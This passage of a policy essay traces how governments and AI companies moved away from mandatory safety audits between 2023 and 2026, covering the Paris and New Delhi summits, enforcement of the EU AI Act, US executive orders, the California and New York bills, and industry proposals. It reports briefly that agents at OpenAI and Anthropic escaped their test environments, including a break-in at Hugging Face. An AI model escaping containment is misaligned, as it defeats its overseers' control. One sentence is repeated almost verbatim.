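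JD Vance, the US vice-president, told the summit that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) quotes him as saying that restricting AI's development would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in ...". He criticised European digital law by name. He also said that when a large incumbent asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. Critics of Altman's licensing proposal, mostly from the other side of politics, had raised the same suspicion in 2023.

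Around sixty countries, including China and India, signed the Paris statement. The United States and Britain refused, for different reasons. The US government offered little formal explanation, and the best guide to its thinking is Vance's speech, in which he objected to regulation that holds the industry back and to foreign rules that bind American firms. A British government spokesperson complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security, which on its face means that Britain found the text too weak. Some observers suspected that Britain simply did not want to sign without the United States, and the renaming of AISI three days later did not dispel that suspicion, but the stated reason is consistent with the work AISI went on doing.

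There is a reasonable case for the Paris summit's change of focus. The UN advisory body had counted seven prominent international AI initiatives outside the UN, including the Bletchley Declaration, and found that 118 countries belonged to none of them. Most of those countries have no frontier developer to inspect and have more immediate worries, such as whether they will have access to the technology. The summit put their concerns on the agenda, and its backers started a foundation with $400 million for AI in the public interest. Not every developer welcomed the change, however, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a missed opportunity.

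The new subjects displaced safety when they could have been discussed alongside it. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) describes meetings so crowded that safety now competes with promises to spread AI faster. The G7 drifted the same way. Kraus points out that its June 2025 statement on AI does not contain the word "safety".

The New Delhi summit in February 2026 continued on the same course. Eighty-eight countries and organisations, including China, adopted a non-binding declaration. The United States could sign this time because the declaration required so little of it. *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that leading companies also made voluntary commitments to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to test those systems better in underrepresented languages and cultures. Such tests can show whether a model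 works well in Hindi or Swahili, but they have little to do with whether it is dangerous. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute said that delegates had discussed loss of control in the corridors with more urgency than ever, but that none of this reached the official outcome. In his speech, Kratsios again rejected centralised oversight.

### What the EU can demand

Europe's own doubts began before the second Trump administration. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act and proposed that developers regulate themselves. Eighteen months earlier, France had argued that the Act should cover such models. Kraus connects France's reversal with Mistral, a French developer founded in 2023. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and former minister for digital affairs, warned that the cost of compliance could kill the company.

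The three governments at least partly lost that argument. The Act, in force since August 2024, requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses systemic risk. The Commission says systemic risks include chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

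The Commission enforces this chapter through its AI Office, and it can go through four steps:

1. It can demand documents, including the results of the provider's own safety tests, and any further information it needs to check compliance.
2. If the documents do not settle the matter, or if independent experts have warned of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint outsiders to do so. The provider has to give access through a software interface or by other technical means, up to and including the source code.
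3. It can require the provider to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. It can fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Withholding documents or access is itself a ground for a fine.

This is a power to inspect models and records. Anthropic could refuse to send Mythos 5.1 to AISI without penalty, but the Commission could fine it a share of its revenue for a similar refusal. The power is still narrower than the inspectorate some people imagined in 2023. The chapter on models gives officials no right to enter a provider's offices, although the Act as passed also gave the AI Office the broader powers of a product-safety authority over systems that a company builds on its own model, such as a chatbot. A provider also does not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, so the Act requires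 less in that respect than the licence Altman described to the Senate.

The Act's duties are general, so the Commission had independent experts draft a code of practice, which it published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary and gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. The code's safety chapter commits signatories to bring in independent evaluators for their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already known to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code, while Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. It must still comply with the Act and has to prove its compliance some other way.

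The duties applied from August 2025, but the powers to enforce them came a year later. MLex reported at the time that the Commission would rely in the meantime on alerts from a panel of scientific experts, whom it was still recruiting. The Commission announced the appointment of the panel's sixty members in June 2026, two months before the enforcement powers began, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). For most of that year, the EU therefore had hardly any means of checking on the frontier developers its rules covered.

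### The first inquiries

The powers took effect on 2 August 2026, within weeks of the news that agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their test environments. The Commission used them the same month to order leading developers to supply information on cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Virkkunen would not name the developers. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) explains that some providers got no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

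OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that had received formal requests by October, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) adds, from the same report, that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and then sent the formal requests. The Commission asked developers about security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, and about external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models.

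On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which might open that month or in January. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), a spokesperson would say only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission is therefore using the first of the four steps, but there is no public sign yet that it has used the second and examined a model against a company's wishes.

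Whether the Act covers these incidents is disputed. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. Several lawyers conclude that the incidents fall outside the law. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Another argument on the Commission's side is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The companies never meant to test in such conditions, but Hugging Face is a real-world platform. Virkkunen has maintained that the existing rules are adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

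If the lawyers are right, the EU's right of access begins around the time a model goes on sale, which is too late to address the dangers during development that worried Apollo Research. A court may have to decide, and that could take years.

The AI Office also has limited capacity. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety. They are responsible for every frontier model sold in the EU. By October, critics in Europe were complaining about the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

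The EU retreated in other areas. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a proposed directive on liability for harm done by AI, and Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in applying the Act. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus then took effect on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review reported that month that the package postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. The first set of duties had been due to apply within a week of the package taking effect.

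The Omnibus did not change the August 2026 date for general-purpose models. OpenAI had lobbied in 2022 to keep its models out of the high-risk class. By 2026 the duties for that class were on hold, but the Commission was sending OpenAI questions under the chapter on general-purpose models.

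## How US policy moved from licensing to voluntary audits

No federal law gives American officials the access to AI models that the EU's AI Office has. President Joe Biden imposed the first binding federal demand on frontier developers through Executive Order 14110, which he signed on 30 October 2023, five months after Altman asked the Senate to introduce licensing.

### What Biden's order required

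The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) told the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company training a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a general model that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. The company had to report:

- its current and planned training, and how it protected that work from attackers
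- who held the model's weights and how they guarded them
- the results of its red-team tests, in which people try to provoke dangerous behaviour from a model, and what it had done about them

The duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report their location and capacity. The main threshold was ten times the one the EU later chose. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the best-known model at the time was well below the US threshold.

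The order required the companies to report to the government, but it gave officials no right to enter a laboratory, examine a model or stop a release. The companies wrote the reports themselves, and until officials issued guidance on red-teaming, the companies had to hand over only the results of tests they had chosen to run. Unlike the Bletchley statement, the order was compulsory. Biden based it on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government require information from industry for national defence. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it never finished the rule.

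The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal the order, and Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, within hours of returning to office. The voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not depend on the order and remained in place.

Trump's AI Action Plan followed on 23 July. Insurance Journal's *‘AI Action Plan’ Does Not Address AGI, Superintelligence, or Alternate Intelligence* (2025) lists its three pillars as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The plan kept government testing. CAISI was to evaluate frontier models, in partnership with their developers, for national security risks such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It was also to examine Chinese models. The plan did not restore the duty to report, so developers could choose not to take part.

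### What the companies asked for in 2025

The White House had invited comments on the plan early that year. In its March submission, OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership between the federal government and industry. Companies would share knowledge and access to models, and in return the government would relieve them of state AI laws. OpenAI counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures and argued that complying with such laws would help China catch up.

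On 8 May Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee. Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be to adopt a heavy-handed, European-style system of prior approval, and Altman said it would be "disastrous". He wanted one federal framework with a "light touch". Cruz's question was misleading, since the EU has no such approval for general-purpose models. But Altman had asked in 2023 for a licence that an agency could revoke, which is a form of government approval. He had said earlier that licences were for much more capable future systems. That condition could have reconciled the two answers, but he did not repeat it.

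Google also wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models, and argued that developers should not be liable for misuse they could not see or control. Meta defended models that anyone can download and also asked for relief from state rules. Neither company had campaigned for an inspection agency in 2023, so their submissions are weaker evidence of a change of mind than OpenAI's.

Anthropic, by contrast, asked the government to build up its ability to test any powerful model, foreign or domestic, and to keep the institute that became CAISI. Its submission did not ask the federal government to override state laws, but it did not ask for compulsory audits either. The campaigners had changed their position less. The Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for AI Action Plan* still called for mandatory "off-switches" and a ban on models with superhuman powers of persuasion.

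### The audit clauses that disappeared

State legislators had meanwhile written outside audits into three bills. None became law with its audit clause intact.

| Bill | Outside audit proposed | What survived |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | A yearly independent audit from 2026, with a redacted report for the public and the full one available to the attorney general | Nothing; the governor vetoed the bill |
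| California SB 53 (2025) | A yearly independent audit from 2030, in a version of July 2025 | A duty to describe how the developer uses outside assessors |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | A yearly independent audit, in an early version | Disclosure and incident reporting, with a state office to oversee them |

SB 1047 was the most demanding of these bills. It would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down and let the state sue them over serious harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI argued that safety rules for frontier models belonged in federal law, although no such federal bill was close to passing. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of how they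 were used, and that small specialised models might be just as dangerous.

Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, introduced SB 53 the next year, which mainly requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. A company can comply by stating truthfully how much or how little it relies on outsiders, much as it could under the Seoul commitments. New York's legislators dropped the audit clause from the RAISE Act before passing it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought it close to California's law.

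In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei later explained why Anthropic had settled for disclosure and helped to pass both laws. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so early rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Evidence gathered through disclosure, he argued, could shape stricter laws later. This is a reasonable argument against detailed technical rules, but it is less convincing against an audit of whether a company follows its own safety framework, because the company has already written down the standard.

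### The attempt to override the states

Under federal pre-emption, a national law or policy overrides state laws on the same matter. Congress can replace state rules with a national standard, or forbid them without replacing them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives took the second approach, passing a large budget bill that included a ten-year freeze on most state AI regulation. The Senate's version used federal broadband money to pressure states into accepting the freeze.

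Supporters of the freeze wanted to spare companies many inconsistent laws that might weaken the US against China. A bipartisan group of state attorneys general opposed it, as did Amodei, who called it "far too blunt an instrument", according to *In 10 years, all bets are off*. He asked for a federal disclosure standard instead. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that he also noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already published safety policies, though no federal law required it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the freeze.

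Trump tried again by executive order in December 2025. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones and withhold some broadband funds from states that had them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so California's and New York's laws were left in place. The order also called for a "minimally burdensome" national framework. The White House (2026) proposed one in March 2026 that would pre-empt state AI laws and create no new regulator. Congress had not enacted it by December 2026.

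### Why support retreated

The change of administration explains the repeal of Biden's order, but not much of what happened in the states. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 before the 2024 election, and he and Hochul are Democrats, as are the majorities in both legislatures. OpenAI had also opposed SB 1047 in August 2024. Several companies had already been asking for less regulation when Trump's return made it easier to do so and Vance signaled in his Paris speech that the administration would listen.

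Competition with China became a more influential argument after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones. Trump gave the same reason for hesitating over a mild order in 2026. But Anthropic, which worried about China at least as much as OpenAI did, concluded that the United States should both restrict chip exports and test American models.

Differing state laws are a weak reason for dropping audits, though they do burden a company that has to follow rules on deepfakes, hiring and chatbots in fifty states. Very few of the 781 bills OpenAI counted dealt with frontier safety, and the two of those that became law that year ended up nearly alike. Companies troubled only by inconsistency could have asked for a single strict federal law, as Altman had in 2023.

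Commercial interest fits the timing better. By 2025 a developer could lose customers over a delay of a few weeks. That August a political fund called Leading the Future started with more than $100 million to fight state AI rules. Its backers included Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who had written the company's 2023 call for inspections with two colleagues. Karpf argues that technology develops in whatever direction is profitable unless regulation changes the incentives. But commercial interest can explain almost any position a company takes. Anthropic's critics, for example, also attribute its support for stricter rules to self-interest.

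Politicians were probably the group most influenced by doubt that the risks were near. Amodei recalls that in those years most policymakers saw AI as something like the latest consumer app. Such doubt is harder to attribute to the developers, since OpenAI and Anthropic were publicly predicting extraordinary progress within a few years. In 2026, the US government took up testing again within weeks of seeing a model that could find serious flaws in the world's software, which supports the view that doubt had influenced governments.

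Polls suggest that the public did not join the retreat, although no well-known series asks every year about inspecting AI companies. The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether AI's growing role in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in 2023, then stayed almost level at 51 per cent in 2024 and 50 per cent in 2025. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent wanted rules for AI safety even if development slowed. Concern about AI does not necessarily mean support for an inspectorate, but voters gave politicians little reason to abandon the idea.

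### The voluntary order of June 2026

Anthropic's Claude Mythos, announced in April 2026, was the model that alarmed Washington. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump killed his own AI order* that the Treasury secretary and the head of the Federal Reserve called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about it. On 21 May, Trump was due to sign an order on testing such models, with executives attending, but he cancelled because he disliked the text. He told reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead. He signed a version of the order on 2 June without a ceremony.

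Under the order, developers may give the government access to the most advanced models for 30 days before release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency leads the process of deciding which models qualify. Officials can use the time to raise concerns privately with the developer and to prepare the government's own defences. They cannot delay the release, and the order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirements". Access to the models is voluntary, whereas Biden had required companies to send reports but not to share the models themselves.

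Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed it. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, did too, but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute worried about the discretion given to the agency's director, which a government could use against a company it was in dispute with. The risk was real, since Anthropic was then in a legal fight with the administration over a Pentagon contract. This discretion is a serious objection to any strong inspectorate, and people who want one need to explain how they would limit it.

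In the same week, a bipartisan pair in the House released a stricter proposal, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft of more than 250 pages that would make third-party audits mandatory. For three years it would override state laws on how companies develop models, but states could still regulate how people use AI. On 23 July Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, with four co-sponsors, introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act, whose full title includes "Independent Evaluation". *Congress moves at tech pace* calls the seven weeks between draft and bill fast for Congress on any subject.

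### The accord of 29 September

According to PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), the break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents at other developers prompted another round of demands, including Amodei's September call for a slower pace, but neither Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to act. Trump instead invited company leaders to the White House on 29 September to sign a short agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI in general.

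The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of controls and auditing that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including whether it breaks into systems it has no business in.
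2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The third layer brings back the outside audit that California and New York had removed from their bills. It covers training, which the tests promised in July 2023 had mostly left out, as well as finished models. But the accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. If an auditor finds that the controls have failed, the accord leaves the response to the company's own board.

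The signatories accepted that laws might eventually follow. Amodei told reporters the accord was "a start", while David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

### Amodei's proposals for legislation

Amodei had set out his own plan in June. He compared frontier models to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration must certify before they can carry passengers. He wrote that Trump's order moved only "incrementally" towards a greater role for government and that disclosure was no longer enough.

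 Trump's order moved only "incrementally" towards a greater role for government, he wrote, and disclosure was no longer enough.

Under the June plan, a qualified third party would have to test each model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The tester could be a public agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block a release that posed unacceptable risks. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* adds fines tied to worldwide revenue and opposes federal pre-emption unless the federal law is at least as strong as its own proposal.

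OpenAI also wanted federal rules by then, but its *A blueprint for a federal framework* builds on the voluntary commitments and the companies' work with CAISI. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that the blueprint relies on measurements that nobody has agreed on yet, and leaves CAISI to develop them later with the firms it would be measuring. Anthropic's plan has the same problem, because a government that blocks a model for "loss of control" risk needs a defensible way to measure that risk.

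A confidential draft bill that Anthropic had shown to congressional offices leaked in October. It would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The draft would also override some state laws.

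Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft put the June framework into legal language and left out some of what the company wanted (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). The company promised to revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

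Amodei's next proposal, on 30 November, went well beyond the leaked draft. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) names five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the pace of the whole industry. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test every frontier model, and all frontier companies would have to admit evaluators with "roughly employee-like access" (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). The government could block training and internal use as well as releases, through a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions.

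Parekh (2026), in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, thinks this comes close to a licence to train, which would return the debate to Altman's 2023 request and go somewhat further. Altman and Brockman published an essay the same day calling for shared limits on how capable AI becomes, but Parekh found no government role or means of enforcement in it.

### The charge of regulatory capture

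Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. Like critics of licences in 2023, he argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs more easily, and he added that such rules do not work for the many small custom models that businesses use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

Thresholds address much of Sacks's objection. Anthropic's June framework covers only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and only companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. Few of the custom models Sacks mentioned would come near those thresholds. But startups dispute that revenue exemptions free them from compliance costs, according to Lawfare, and safety advocates point out that small downloadable models can be dangerous too. If legislators extended the rules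 to cover those models, Sacks's objection would become much stronger.

Regulatory capture can also produce rules that are too weak. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. The October draft gives that worry some support, and thresholds do not address it. Amodei argues that regulation must be compulsory because self-regulation fails if a single company defects. That argument holds whatever Anthropic's motives are, but it does not settle who should write the law.

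Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take control in January 2027. Senate leaders have promised to make AI a priority. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, told Stanton that some Republicans may now be willing to work with Democrats. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects Trump to veto whatever Congress passes, and overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in both houses.
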